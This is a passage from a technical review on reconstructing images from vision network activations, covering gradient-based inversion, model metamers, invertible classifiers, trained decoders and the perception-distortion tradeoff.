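where Φ(x) stands for the activations of x and Φ₀ for the target activations. The first term is the mismatch. R(x) is a regulariser, which is a penalty for unnatural images, and λ sets how much it counts. Their main regulariser adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth images. A second one discourages extreme pixel values.

For example, a picture might have only two pixels, 5 and 3, and a layer might store only their sum, 8. The search starts from noise, say 1 and 9, which add up to 10. Both pixels affect the sum equally, so the search lowers both by the same amount and stops at 0 and 8. The activations match but the picture is wrong, and the large gap between its pixels is left over from the starting noise. With the smoothness regulariser, the search ends at 4 and 4, which is closer to the original, but this improvement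 comes from the regulariser and not from the layer. If the layer also stores the difference between the pixels, the search without a regulariser ends at 5 and 3 from any starting point.

It matters how small the mismatch is when the search stops. If it is still large, the search has failed, and we learn nothing about what the activations contain. If it is small and the image is close to the original, the activations contained enough information to recover the image that closely, unless the regulariser could have supplied the likeness. If it is small but the image looks different, the search has found a collision, or something close to one. Researchers call such an image a metamer, a term from the study of colour vision, where two different mixtures of wavelengths can look like the same colour.

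### From a photograph to several flamingos

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search on a close copy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which means it slides small filters across the image and passes the results through further filters. The researchers used 100 photographs that the network had not trained on and ran a separate search for the activations at each of its 20 processing steps.

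The search recovered the original image almost exactly from the network's first few steps. From the rest of the convolutional layers, it recovered a recognisable photograph that became fuzzier with depth. The next layers each contain 4,096 numbers, and every number depends on the whole image. From these layers, the search produced parts of the right objects in somewhat different arrangements. From the last layers, a photograph of a flamingo came back as several flamingos, or pieces of them, in different places and sizes.

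Mahendran and Vedaldi measure error by comparing the activations of the reconstruction with those of the original, rather than their pixels. They report the distance as a percentage of the typical distance between the activations of two different photographs. The average error is 10.0% at the first layer and 8.5% at the last, even though reconstructions from the last layer look less like the originals. The last layer has only 1,000 numbers, so a great many images can match it, and the search only has to find one.

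The regulariser strongly affected which image the search found. Making it a hundred times weaker reduced the error at the last layer to 5.3%, but the images barely looked like photographs any more. At the first layer, the strong setting raised the error from 10.0% to 40.8%. A regulariser can therefore make a search look more successful than the activations justify, and it can also stop the search from finding a match that exists.

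### Recovering images from noisy activations

More recently, in *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) ran 64 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, through VGG19, a convolutional network, and through DINOv2 and CLIP, two vision transformers. CLIP learned from images paired with captions. The researchers added random noise to the activations and then searched for an image that matched the noisy version.

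They measured the damage by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two lists of numbers. It is 0 if the lists have the same pattern and about 1 if they are unrelated. To get a distance of c, they added noise with variance σ², using the approximation

c ≈ 1 − 1/√(1 + σ²/Var(h))

where Var(h) is the variance of the original activations. A distance of 0.7 requires noise with about ten times the variance of the activations themselves. Even so, in the lower layers of VGG19, the search recovered images within a correlation distance of 0.1 from the original pixels.

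This works because usually no image could produce the noisy activations. For example, a layer might store one brightness value three times, so that a brightness of 50 becomes (50, 50, 50). Noise might turn this into (58, 41, 54). Every real input gives three equal numbers, so the closest match the search can find is (51, 51, 51), which gives a brightness of 51. The first layer of VGG19 represents an image of 150,528 numbers with over 3.2 million, so it has a lot of this redundancy.

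However, the tolerance of 0.1 is fairly loose. Correlation ignores overall brightness and contrast, so a copy with every pixel value halved would count as perfect. A correlation of 0.9 also leaves 19% of the variance in the pixels unexplained. In a photograph whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 levels, that is a typical error of about 26 levels, or a PSNR of about 20 decibels. You could probably tell what the photograph shows, but might not be able to read the total on a photographed receipt. Many of the recoveries were probably much better, since Onoo and colleagues describe those from the lower to middle layers as near-perfect. They also report the same general trends with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

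### Representation size

Onoo and colleagues use these results to argue for a different definition of representation, under which activations represent a picture if a given reader recovers that picture from them, whatever caused them. The "readout representation" of a picture is the set of all such activations. The usual definition includes only the activations that the picture causes.

The representation size measures how far this set extends. It is the largest correlation distance from the original activations at which the search still recovers the image to within 0.1. These are the averages for the first layer in each of VGG19's five blocks, with the number of activations for a 224 by 224 image:

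| Where the noise was added | Numbers | Representation size |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, without a network | 150,528 | 0.32 |
| Block 1 | 3,211,264 | 0.81 |
| Block 2 | 1,605,632 | 0.78 |
| Block 3 | 802,816 | 0.73 |
| Block 4 | 401,408 | 0.40 |
| Block 5 | 100,352 | 0.11 |

The first row is a control for the image prior. Onoo and colleagues used Deep Image Prior, a method in which a second network generates the image and the search adjusts that network's weights rather than the pixels. This network is untrained, but its structure makes it better at producing smooth, natural-looking images than static, so it could have removed the noise by itself. When they added noise to the pixels and used only this network to remove it, the representation size was 0.32. That is well below the sizes for the first three blocks, so the prior cannot account for those results. It could account for much of the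 result in block 4, where the sizes also varied widely between images (standard deviation 0.30).

They also ran the search on VGG19 without the prior, adjusting the pixels directly, and report that their findings held up.

Block 5 has fewer numbers than the image, so by the dimension argument it must give some different images the same activations if pixels vary continuously. Its small representation size is not evidence of these collisions, because representation size concerns how many activations lead back to one image, not how many images share the same activations. A layer with no collisions could still have a tiny representation size if the slightest noise turned one image's activations into another's.

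For images of random static, the representation size was zero at every layer. Onoo and colleagues take this as a sign that the size depends on the kind of image and how well the network has learned to handle it. Images that VGG19 classified correctly also had larger sizes than ones it got wrong, although they compared only eight of each. But the image prior may be at least partly responsible for the zeros, because it suppresses the fine, irregular detail that static consists of. A lack of room can't explain the zero in the first block, which has 21 times as many numbers as the image.

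The results for CLIP were mixed. In the lower layers, average recovery followed a similar pattern to VGG19. But according to an appendix, searches with the image prior were unstable for CLIP models and often produced a blank image in a single colour, whichever layer they started from. A blank image is unlikely to match a photograph's activations in an early layer of CLIP. The larger of the two CLIP models turns each patch of 588 pixel values into 1,024 numbers, so it has plenty of room for the image. The search most likely got stuck, which would make this a reader failure.

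### Metamers that people cannot recognise

Onoo and colleagues wanted to recover the original image, so a prior that favours natural images was helpful. Leaving the prior out is better for finding other inputs that match the activations. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did this for networks that process images or sound. They started from white noise and took 24,000 steps to match the activations of a natural image or recording. They then asked people what they saw or heard in the results.

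They accepted a metamer only if it passed two tests. Its activations had to be closer to the original's than chance on three measures, each compared with a million random pairs of natural images or sounds. The network also had to classify it the same way as the original. Correlations between the accepted metamers' activations and the originals' were generally close to 1.

For the images, participants saw a picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or aeroplane. The first experiment used five standard classifiers, and the second used five more trained on larger datasets. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photograph, and participants recognised them. Recognition fell from layer to layer, and by the last layers participants did little better than guessing. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, yet the networks put them in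 the same categories as the originals.

The result was the same for sound. Feather and colleagues trained two networks to identify the word in the middle of a two-second recording of speech. Each network first turned the recording into a cochleagram, which imitates the inner ear and shows how much energy the sound has in each frequency band over time. Participants chose from 793 words. They could recognise the words in metamers from early layers, but recognition dropped sharply for later layers. Those metamers sounded like noise, even though the network still classified them as the right word.

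Training with labels did not seem to be the cause. Feather and colleagues also tested image networks trained without labels, which had learned to give similar activations to differently cropped or altered copies of the same image. People couldn't recognise the metamers from these networks' late layers either.

Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's regularisers made metamers from AlexNet more recognisable, but still much less so than natural images. The regularisers also made the activations harder to match. At an early layer, only 2 of 400 attempts with the strongest smoothness setting passed the tests, so Feather and colleagues used a weaker setting there.

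Adversarial training helped more. It repeatedly makes small changes to the training images that cause the network to misclassify them, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. This made late metamers easier to recognise for both images and sounds, though still harder than the originals.

### Why the same search ends so differently

Early layers usually contain enough numbers, and respond strongly enough to each pixel, to largely determine which image the search finds. In later layers, many changes to the image have almost no effect on the activations. The search leaves those aspects of the image almost unchanged, so they keep the starting noise, as in the picture with two pixels.

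In the map that keeps x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 0.001, x₂ has almost no effect on the activations. Because the search minimizes the squared mismatch, an error in x₂ produces a gradient a million times smaller than an equal error in x₁. If the steps are just large enough to correct x₁ at once, then after 24,000 steps x₂ has moved only 2.4% of the way to its correct value. The activations match almost perfectly, but the image is still wrong. This is a near collision rather than an exact one, because x₂ still has a small effect on the activations. With precise enough activations and a better search, someone could still recover it.

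Feather and colleagues' metamers have the same ambiguity. They show that two very different inputs can have nearly the same activations, but not that the activations can be identical. The remaining difference may not matter to a later system that uses rounded or noisy activations, and it doesn't change the classification produced by the later layers of the same network.

The search can fail to find a match because of technical details. Small changes to a negative input don't change a ReLU's output, so backpropagation gives the search no direction to move in. Feather and colleagues had trouble matching layers immediately after a ReLU for this reason. They solved the problem by computing gradients as if the ReLU at the target layer passed every change through. This didn't alter the network or its activations, so any earlier failures at these layers came from the search.

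### A classifier that loses nothing

Using a network with an exact inverse removes the uncertainty about the search. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier of this kind in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Every layer is reversible, and the final layer has as many numbers as the image. Anyone with the whole final layer can calculate the image without searching.

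The classifier uses only 1,000 of these numbers, called logits, to decide which of ImageNet's 1,000 categories an image belongs to. Jacobsen and colleagues call the rest nuisance variables, and a 224 by 224 image would have 149,528 of them. The classifier was wrong on 29.5% of ImageNet test images, compared with 28.7% for VGG19, so its reversible design did not make it unusually inaccurate.

To make a metamer, they took the logits z_s from one image and the nuisance variables z̃_n from another and ran the network F backwards:

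x_met = F⁻¹(z_s, z̃_n)

The resulting picture looked fairly natural and resembled the image that supplied the nuisance variables. But the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as the image that supplied the logits. This method could pair almost any picture with almost any set of logits.

You could therefore recover every pixel from the whole final layer. But the logits leave out most of what a person would notice, so you could not tell from them alone which of these pictures the network had received.

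Ordinary, non-reversible networks have the same weakness. Jacobsen and colleagues used gradient descent to alter an image until ResNet152, a standard classifier, gave it almost the same logits as an image with different content.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. It rewards a network for making the right category likely, but once a few features are enough for that, it gives the network little reason to use others. In one test, a network had to tell whether points in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10. It got every answer right, yet a point could be moved from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. A second classifier that used only the nuisance variables, which the first one ignored, did not make this mistake, so those variables contained the information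 the first one needed. They propose a different loss that also discourages the network from leaving information about the category in the nuisance variables.

### Are the collisions peculiar to one network?

Feather and colleagues found that other classifiers mostly failed to recognise metamers generated from a network's late layers. If those layers discarded only what is irrelevant to recognising objects, other classifiers should have recognised the metamers. The metamers that people found hard to recognise were also hard for other networks. This suggests that many of the collisions come from the quirks of a particular network and not from the task.

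Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by matching several networks at once. An image that produces nearly the same activations as the original in one network may produce quite different ones in another, so fewer images should match in all of them. Their search adjusted the image for ten steps to match one network, then ten steps to match the next, and so on for 40,000 steps.

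For four convolutional networks, the images remained recognisable even when the target layer was 80% of the way through the network. A set of adversarially trained convolutional networks also did well. Vision transformers did worse. Adversarially trained transformers gave natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified, and ordinary transformers gave images that looked unnatural and were hard to classify. Lukas and colleagues scored the images with other networks and standard image measures, and did not test human recognition as Feather and colleagues did.

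This is good evidence that different networks lose different information. But the search used activations from several networks, so the result doesn't mean that any one network's activations are more informative. Someone who stole the activations of only one network still couldn't tell apart the images that collide in it.

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched directly for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image at one layer while keeping the response of a chosen unit in a later layer about the same. Their method adjusts the input to an image generator by trial and selection. Because it doesn't need gradients, it could also work on brain cells, where gradients aren't available.

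In ResNet50, a common convolutional classifier, searching for differences in the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, while searching for differences in middle and late layers mainly changed texture and pose. As the differences moved to deeper layers, the images became harder for people and other networks to classify if the network had been adversarially trained, and easier if it had not. The benefit that Feather and colleagues found for adversarial training may therefore depend on which differences a researcher looks for.

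These images are much looser matches than Feather and colleagues' metamers. Tausani and colleagues tried to keep only one unit's response steady, not a whole layer's, and in their first tests that response still fell by 34% on average. The results show which image changes a single unit tolerates, but activations in the rest of the layer may well have differed.

People also miss differences between images, which complicates comparing them with networks. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAME* that testing a network's metamers on people reveals only the human metamers that the network suggests. They instead changed a photograph in directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet50, using each participant's answers to find when the change became noticeable. People were less sensitive to changes in texture statistics from an early layer than to changes from a late one. An early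 layer can therefore record differences that a person looking at a reconstruction would not notice.

### Collisions between photographs

Feather and colleagues' late-layer metamers pair a photograph with an image that looks like noise. Judging from the activations alone, either could have been the input, but knowing that the input came from a camera rules out the noise. So two inputs with matching activations prove that a late layer has destroyed the information about a number plate only if both are realistic photographs.

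Jacobsen and colleagues' pictures come closer to this, at least for logits, because both images in each pair look like photographs. But they are still artificial and could contain faint patterns that no camera would produce. Mahendran and Vedaldi make a similar point about SIFT, an older, hand-designed way of describing images. In 2011, Tatu and colleagues had shown that they could give any two images nearly identical SIFT descriptions, but only by adding fine, structured noise that natural images are very unlikely to contain.

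A decoder trained on many photographs and their activations captures much more about what photographs look like than a smoothness penalty does. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained such a decoder in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* and could reconstruct an image's colours and rough outlines even from a classifier's output probabilities.

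## Training a decoder to turn activations back into images

A search has to start again for every image, and it needs a working copy of the network so that it can run it thousands of times. Dosovitskiy and Brox, whose paper on decoders appeared in its final form in 2016, moved the slow part to the beginning. Their decoder takes a long time to train, but it then turns any set of activations into a picture in a single pass. They worked with convolutional networks, and later researchers have used the same recipe for vision transformers:

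1. Take an encoder that someone has already trained and freeze it.
2. Run many photographs through it and store each one together with its activations at the chosen layer.
3. Train a second network, the decoder, to produce the photograph from the activations.
4. Test the decoder on photographs that were not in its training set.

Training a decoder doesn't require access to the encoder's weights. If an online service accepts photographs and returns activations, a customer can collect the pairs and train a decoder on them. That decoder might also work on activations from other people's photographs.

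Testing the decoder on new photographs matters because activations can identify a photograph without describing it, as a shelf mark identifies a library book. A large decoder could memorise which activations belong to which training photograph, but that wouldn't help it reconstruct new ones. If it reconstructs those correctly, the activations must describe them in a way the decoder has learned to use.

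### Blurry fences and invented ones

The quality of the reconstruction depends a lot on which errors the training penalises. The simplest choice is a pixel loss, such as the squared difference between each pixel of the reconstruction and the same pixel of the original.

A decoder trained to minimise squared error usually produces blurry images, because its average error is lowest when it outputs the average of all the photographs that could have produced the activations. Suppose the activations indicate that a photograph contains a fence with black and pale bars, but not exactly where the bars are, so a given pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 200. If the decoder always outputs 100, it is always off by 100, and its squared error is 10,000. If it outputs 0 or 200 at random, it is off by 200 half the time, and its average squared error is 20,000. The decoder therefore learns to make the fence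 a uniform grey.

If a decoder reconstructs a fence as a grey smear, a perceptual loss, usually LPIPS, penalises it because the smear lacks the fence's texture. An adversarial loss goes further by training another network to tell reconstructions from real photographs and penalising the decoder whenever that network succeeds. This trains the decoder to produce sharp bars, even if their positions are guesses.

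In the fence example, guessing doubles the squared error, which lowers the PSNR by 3 decibels, even though most people would prefer the picture with bars. Comparing the PSNR of two encoders is therefore unfair if their decoders used different losses.

### A lower bound without an upper bound

Write x for a photograph, f for its activations, R for the decoder and x̄(f) for the average of all the photographs that could have produced f, weighted by how likely they are. For any decoder,

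E‖x − R(f)‖² = E‖x − x̄(f)‖² + E‖x̄(f) − R(f)‖²

where E is the average over all photographs. The first term on the right is the error that no decoder can avoid. The second is the extra error from this particular decoder, which is a form of reader failure. A test on new photographs measures only the sum.

If the typical measured error is 15 brightness levels, the unavoidable error is at most 15 levels. This sets a lower bound on how much information about the image the activations contain, provided the decoder couldn't have come that close from its prior alone. But a typical error of 50 levels sets no upper bound on that information, because all of the error might come from the decoder. If no two photographs have exactly the same activations, the unavoidable error is zero, however bad the reconstructions look. Rounding can raise this error above zero, but the test can't measure by how much.

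The same problem affects comparisons between encoders. If a decoder reconstructs images better from encoder A's activations than from encoder B's, A's activations are easier for that kind of decoder to decode. B's activations may contain just as much information about the image, but in a form that needs a larger decoder or more training.

### Comparing SigLIP with SigLIP2

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) uses decoders to compare two encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP, a variant of CLIP, was trained only to match images with their captions. SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions, predict hidden parts of an image, and produce consistent outputs for different views of the same image (self-distillation).

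Their decoder has four transformer blocks, followed by layers that enlarge the grid of patch tokens to the size of the image. They trained it to minimize squared pixel error on 115,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and kept another 4,000 for validation. Before decoding, they scaled every token's vector to length 1, because CLIP-style encoders produce a few unusually long vectors. The decoder therefore couldn't use information stored in the lengths.

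They repeated the comparison at four image sizes, from 224 by 224 to 512 by 512 pixels. To score a reconstruction, they ran it and the original through a separate CLIP model and measured how closely the two pooled vectors pointed in the same direction. They repeated this with a large SigLIP2 model. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 scored higher at every size with both scoring models, and every difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

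Since the architectures match, the difference must come from training. Predicting hidden parts of an image may require more local detail than matching a caption such as "a dog on a beach". But SigLIP2 added several objectives at once and learned from captions in many languages, while SigLIP used only English ones, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The scores also mostly reflect whether a reconstruction shows the same things as the original, so one with slightly wrong colours or an unreadable street sign could still score well.

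Larger images gave better reconstructions, even though the encoder produces one activation per pixel value at all four sizes. At 512 pixels, each patch covers about a fifth of the scene area it covers at 224 pixels, so neighbouring pixels are more alike and there is less detail to encode in the same 768 numbers. The scoring may exaggerate the improvement, because the CLIP model takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, and shrinking a 512-pixel reconstruction to that size averages away some of its errors.

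Allakhverdov and colleagues also tested other encoders, including DINOv2 and SAM, a model that outlines objects in images. Encoders with larger inputs or more image-based training tended to score higher. The two effects are hard to separate because many of these encoders differ in both input size and training, and SAM's input is 1,024 pixels wide.

### Swapping red and blue inside the encoder

A decoder can also help show how an encoder stores a property. Allakhverdov and colleagues took 1,024 photographs, swapped the red and blue values of every pixel, and ran both versions through SigLIP2. They then looked for a single 768 × 768 matrix Q that would turn each patch token of the original into the matching token of the swapped version:

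f*ₖₗ = Q fₖₗ

Here k and l give the position of the patch, and Q is the same for every position and every photograph.

They required Q to be orthogonal, meaning it preserves lengths and angles. Swapping red and blue twice restores the photograph, so they also required that applying Q twice restore the activations. A matrix that meets both conditions leaves some directions unchanged and reverses the directions at right angles to them.

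Pixel values behave the same way. Suppose a pixel has red 200, green 50 and blue 100. Swapping red and blue leaves green at 50 and the sum of red and blue at 300, but changes red minus blue from 100 to −100. If SigLIP2 stores something like red minus blue in its own set of directions, then reversing those directions should swap red and blue and leave everything else unchanged.

When the researchers applied Q to the activations of new photographs and decoded the result, the pictures looked almost identical to the ones they got by swapping the pixels before running the encoder and decoder.

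This structure is in the activations themselves and doesn't just result from the conditions on Q. The researchers checked this by fitting two more matrices, one that only had to be orthogonal and one with no conditions at all. In both, the eigenvalues, which measure how much a matrix stretches, shrinks or reverses particular directions, clustered near +1 (unchanged) and −1 (reversed).

This is good evidence that the last layer of SigLIP2 still distinguishes red from blue, and that the encoder stores the difference in the same way across positions and photographs. If the encoder had discarded it, the two versions of each photograph would have had the same activations, and there would have been no directions to reverse. Each reversed direction can mix many of a token's 768 numbers, but a plain matrix can still change the colours without disturbing the shapes.

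The experiment is weaker evidence about how precisely the encoder stores colour, because the researchers judged the match by eye and swapping red and blue is a drastic change. An encoder that had merged similar shades of blue could probably still pass this test.

They found a similar pattern for a milder change, multiplying the blue values by 0.9. The best matrix left some directions unchanged and shrank the others. Applying it 12 times produced pictures with much less blue, as expected, since multiplying by 0.9 that many times leaves about 28% of the original value.

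They also fitted a matrix that turned the activations of grey photographs into those of the colour versions. It gave plausible colours to skin, grass and sky. The activations of a grey photograph can't contain a car's actual colour, so the matrix must have supplied typical colours for the kinds of things in the picture.

### Decoders for image generators

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, trained a decoder for use in image generation. Many image generators create a compact code for a picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels. The code usually comes from an autoencoder such as SD-VAE, which is trained only to reproduce images. They replaced this code with the patch tokens of a frozen encoder and trained a vision transformer to decode them, using pixel, perceptual and adversarial losses. They call the combination a representation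 autoencoder.

Many researchers had assumed that encoders trained to recognise things would be bad for reconstructing images because they discard fine detail. The table gives the results on ImageNet's validation images at 256 by 256 pixels. The last column shows how often a linear classifier, given the same activations, picked the correct category out of 1,000.

| Encoder | Main training task | Numbers per image | Reconstruction FID | Classification accuracy |
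|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 196,608 | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2 | Give consistent outputs for different views | 196,608 | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP2 | Match images with captions, plus other tasks | 196,608 | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | Reproduce the image | 4,096 | 0.62 | 8.0% |

All three frozen encoders did better than SD-VAE, which is at a disadvantage because it represents the image with 1/48 as many numbers. MAE did best by far, which fits its training to predict the missing pixels of partly hidden images. But its activations were less useful for classification than those of the other two.

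Zheng and colleagues conclude that the MAE result challenges the belief that such encoders can't recover pixel-level detail. Reconstruction FID is weak evidence for this conclusion, because the score can be good even when fine details, such as the hairs on a dog, are in the wrong places in every image.

The original method does less well on PSNR. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a reconstruction FID of 0.60 for it but a PSNR of 18.93 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 29 brightness levels out of 255. The reconstructions therefore look realistic as a group, but many of their pixels are far from the original values. The adversarial loss may explain part of this gap between realism and pixel accuracy, as with the fence.

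Decoder size also mattered: with the same DINOv2 activations, reconstruction FID improved from 0.58 with the smallest decoder to 0.49 with the largest. At least that much of the smallest decoder's shortfall therefore came from its failure to use information that was in the activations.

### Fine detail is easier to recover from earlier layers

The original representation autoencoder uses only the encoder's last layer. Singh and colleagues instead add up the patch tokens of the last K layers of DINOv3-L, a 24-layer successor to DINOv2:

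x = z₂₅₋ₖ + … + z₂₄

where z₂₄ is the last layer's output and x now stands for the activations that the decoder receives. They don't retrain the encoder. The sum has the same size as a single layer, 256 tokens of 1,024 numbers each, so the decoder doesn't get any more numbers to work with.

Adding earlier layers steadily improved the reconstructions. PSNR rose from 19.44 decibels with the last two layers to 23.30 with the last eight and 27.04 with the last 23, while SSIM rose from 0.502 to 0.663 and then 0.806. The typical pixel error fell from about 27 levels with two layers to 11 with 23. LPIPS improved from 0.153 with seven layers to 0.087 with 23. Linear classifiers were about equally accurate on the last layer alone (85.4%) and on the sum of 23 layers (85.2%), so the sum added detail without losing information about the category.

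These figures don't show whether the earlier layers help because there are more of them or because each contains more recoverable detail. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, tested single layers of the same encoder. They trained one decoder on averages of randomly chosen layers, dropping each layer with 95% probability at each training step, so the average usually covered only one or two of the 23. They compared it with two other decoders, one trained only on the average of seven later layers and one trained only on the average of all 23. Each cell gives PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

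| Decoder trained on | Tested on one middle layer | Tested on seven later layers | Tested on all 23 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets of layers | 25.13 / 0.735 / 0.115 | 23.77 / 0.678 / 0.144 | 27.52 / 0.826 / 0.088 |
| Seven later layers | 17.50 / 0.491 / 0.281 | 22.58 / 0.626 / 0.153 | 18.37 / 0.531 / 0.211 |
| All 23 layers | 14.31 / 0.447 / 0.384 | 12.51 / 0.369 / 0.517 | 27.04 / 0.806 / 0.091 |

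The decoder trained on random sets did better with one middle layer than with the average of seven later ones. So the improvement doesn't come simply from combining more layers.

Du and colleagues also measured each layer's contribution by adding layers one at a time in many random orders and averaging the gain in PSNR. The five earliest layers contributed most. Removing just one early layer lowered PSNR by up to 3 decibels for the decoder trained on all 23 layers, but by less than half a decibel for the decoder trained on random sets of layers. This suggests that the early layers contain much of the same detail, and that the decoder trained on all 23 had learned to depend on an exact combination of them.

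The later layers may still contain the fine detail. They can't contain more information about the image than the earlier layers from which the network computes them, but they may contain almost as much. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector it received, so early detail can persist to the end as a small part of a much larger vector. Like the x₂ that an earlier example multiplied by 0.001, it would still be there but easy to miss.

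The table shows that a reconstruction can be poor because of the decoder, even when the activations retain much of the image. Given the same activations from the middle layer, one decoder reached 14.31 decibels and another 25.13, which correspond to typical pixel errors of 49 and 14 levels. Someone with only the first decoder might have concluded that the layer had lost most of the image. That decoder had never been trained on activations from a single layer, so its failure is not surprising, but less obvious shortcomings also matter. When Singh and colleagues trained their decoder for the 23-layer sum on more data, its PSNR rose from 27.04 to 29.13 decibels with the encoder unchanged.

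The choice of score can change the ranking too. On all 23 layers, the decoder trained on random sets had better PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS than the decoder trained on all 23, but its reconstruction FID was worse (0.42 compared with 0.18). Its pictures were closer to their originals but, as a group, looked less like the real set. The first three scores are more relevant to recovering a particular photograph.

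### How many numbers does a decoder need?

Within one family of encoders, the number of activations made little difference to reconstruction FID. Zheng and colleagues tested three sizes of DINOv2, which represent an image with 98,304, 196,608 and 262,144 numbers, and got FIDs of 0.52, 0.49 and 0.52. Even the smallest, which uses half as many numbers as the image has pixel values, may have used more than reconstruction required, although FID could easily miss a loss of fine detail.

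In *One Layer Is Enough*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately compressed each patch token of a frozen encoder into a much shorter vector, using one attention layer and a matrix. One decoder then rebuilt the original tokens, and a second turned those into pixels. A deeper compressor gave worse reconstructions than the single attention layer. Gao and colleagues think this is because rebuilding the tokens is an easy task, so a powerful compressor learns to discard whatever the task doesn't directly reward.

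They first trained the pixel decoder on the encoder's own tokens with some noise added. Without further training, it also produced good pictures from the rebuilt tokens. They take this as a sign that the short vectors preserve most of the information in the tokens. But the pictures they judged came from an image generator and had no originals to compare against, so the result is stronger evidence that the pictures are realistic than that compression preserves fine detail.

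*Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026) went much further and discarded all the patch tokens. Some vision transformers have a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't belong to any part of the image. They exchange information with the patch tokens at every layer, which gives the network somewhere to process information about the whole image and reduces artefacts in the patch tokens. The encoders in this work have four registers of 768 numbers each, or 3,072 in total.

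A decoder that received only the four registers recovered some colours and textures, such as those of grass and clouds, but most of the objects and the layout were missing. The paper illustrates this with only a handful of pictures and mostly studies adding the registers to the full set of patch tokens. For DINOv2, adding the registers raised the PSNR from 19.49 to 19.73 decibels and lowered the reconstruction FID from 0.52 to 0.47, even though it increased the number of activations by less than 2%. DINOv3 showed a similar gain in PSNR and a smaller improvement in FID.

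The registers may contain information that the patch tokens lack, or the same information in a more convenient form. To see what the decoder used them for, Drexlin and colleagues recoloured a copy of each photograph and decoded the original's patch tokens together with the copy's registers. The average colour of the reconstruction moved about halfway towards that of the copy, so the decoder takes much of the overall colour from the registers even when it has every patch token. When they combined the patch tokens of one photograph with the registers of an unrelated one, the brightness shifted towards that of the second photograph in 19 out of 20 cases.

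The size of the registers doesn't explain why the decoder couldn't recover the objects from them alone. SD-VAE's decoder can rebuild whole scenes from 4,096 numbers, only about a third more than the four registers contain. But SD-VAE is trained to pack the scene into those numbers, while nothing in DINOv2's training requires the registers to encode where things are, because the patch tokens can do that. The registers might still contain traces of the layout that a better decoder could find.

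## Telling recovered detail from invented detail

When a decoder fills gaps from its prior, the picture alone doesn't show which details came from the activations. This uncertainty is harder to see in a sharp reconstruction than in a blurry one. Blau and Michaeli proved that a decoder with incomplete information generally can't maximize realism and accuracy at the same time.

### Realism costs accuracy

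Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, distinguish between distortion and perceptual quality. Distortion is the average difference between a reconstruction and its original. Perceptual quality is how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural images, whatever their originals were:

distortion = E[Δ(X, X̂)]

perceptual quality = d(p_X, p_X̂)

Here X is the original, X̂ is the reconstruction, Δ is any measure of the difference between two images, and d is any measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Lower is better for both.

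If the activations don't show where a fence's bars are, a decoder can output a grey fence or guess the bars. The same choice arises for a single pixel that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, when the activations contain no information about its value. Always outputting the mean, 0.5, gives grey and a squared error of 0.25. Picking 0 or 1 at random gives a crisp pixel but an average squared error of 0.5.

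The table adds two more decoders. The last column shows how often an ideal observer could tell whether a pixel was real or came from the decoder, if both were equally likely.

| Decoder's output | Average squared error | Observer's success |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.5 half the time, otherwise 0 or 1 at random | 0.375 | 75% |
| 0 or 1 at random | 0.5 | 50% |
| Always 1 | 0.5 | 75% |

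If a decoder's average error D is between 0.25 and 0.5, the observer's success rate is at least 1.5 − 2D. The rate is higher than this minimum for some decoders, such as the one that always outputs 1.

Blau and Michaeli prove that accuracy trades off against realism for every measure of distortion, including SSIM and differences in a trained network's activations. The trade-off disappears when the activations used for recovery determine the image, because a perfect copy is both accurate and realistic.

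Blau and Michaeli also show that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error, a loss of 3 decibels of PSNR. A decoder can achieve this by picking at random from all the images that could have produced the activations, giving each its correct probability. As a group, its outputs are indistinguishable from natural images, and its squared error is exactly twice the minimum. When they compared 16 programs for enlarging small images, the most realistic ones had a typical pixel error nearly √2 times that of the most accurate, which is close to a doubling of the squared error.

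Choosing the single most likely image doesn't solve the problem either. Blau and Michaeli added noise to images from a collection of handwritten digits in which one image in eleven was blank. The digits all differed slightly but the blanks were identical, so a blank was the most likely single image whenever the noise hid the digit. As they increased the noise, more of the restored images came out blank.

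The trade-off also applies to file compression. According to *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022), reconstructions that minimise distortion in any lossy format have different statistics from real images. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli added a realism requirement to Shannon's formula for the lowest possible distortion at a given bit rate.

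### FID ignores which picture belongs to which

Reconstruction FID measures perceptual quality, not distortion. It depends only on the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the classifier's activations for each set of images:

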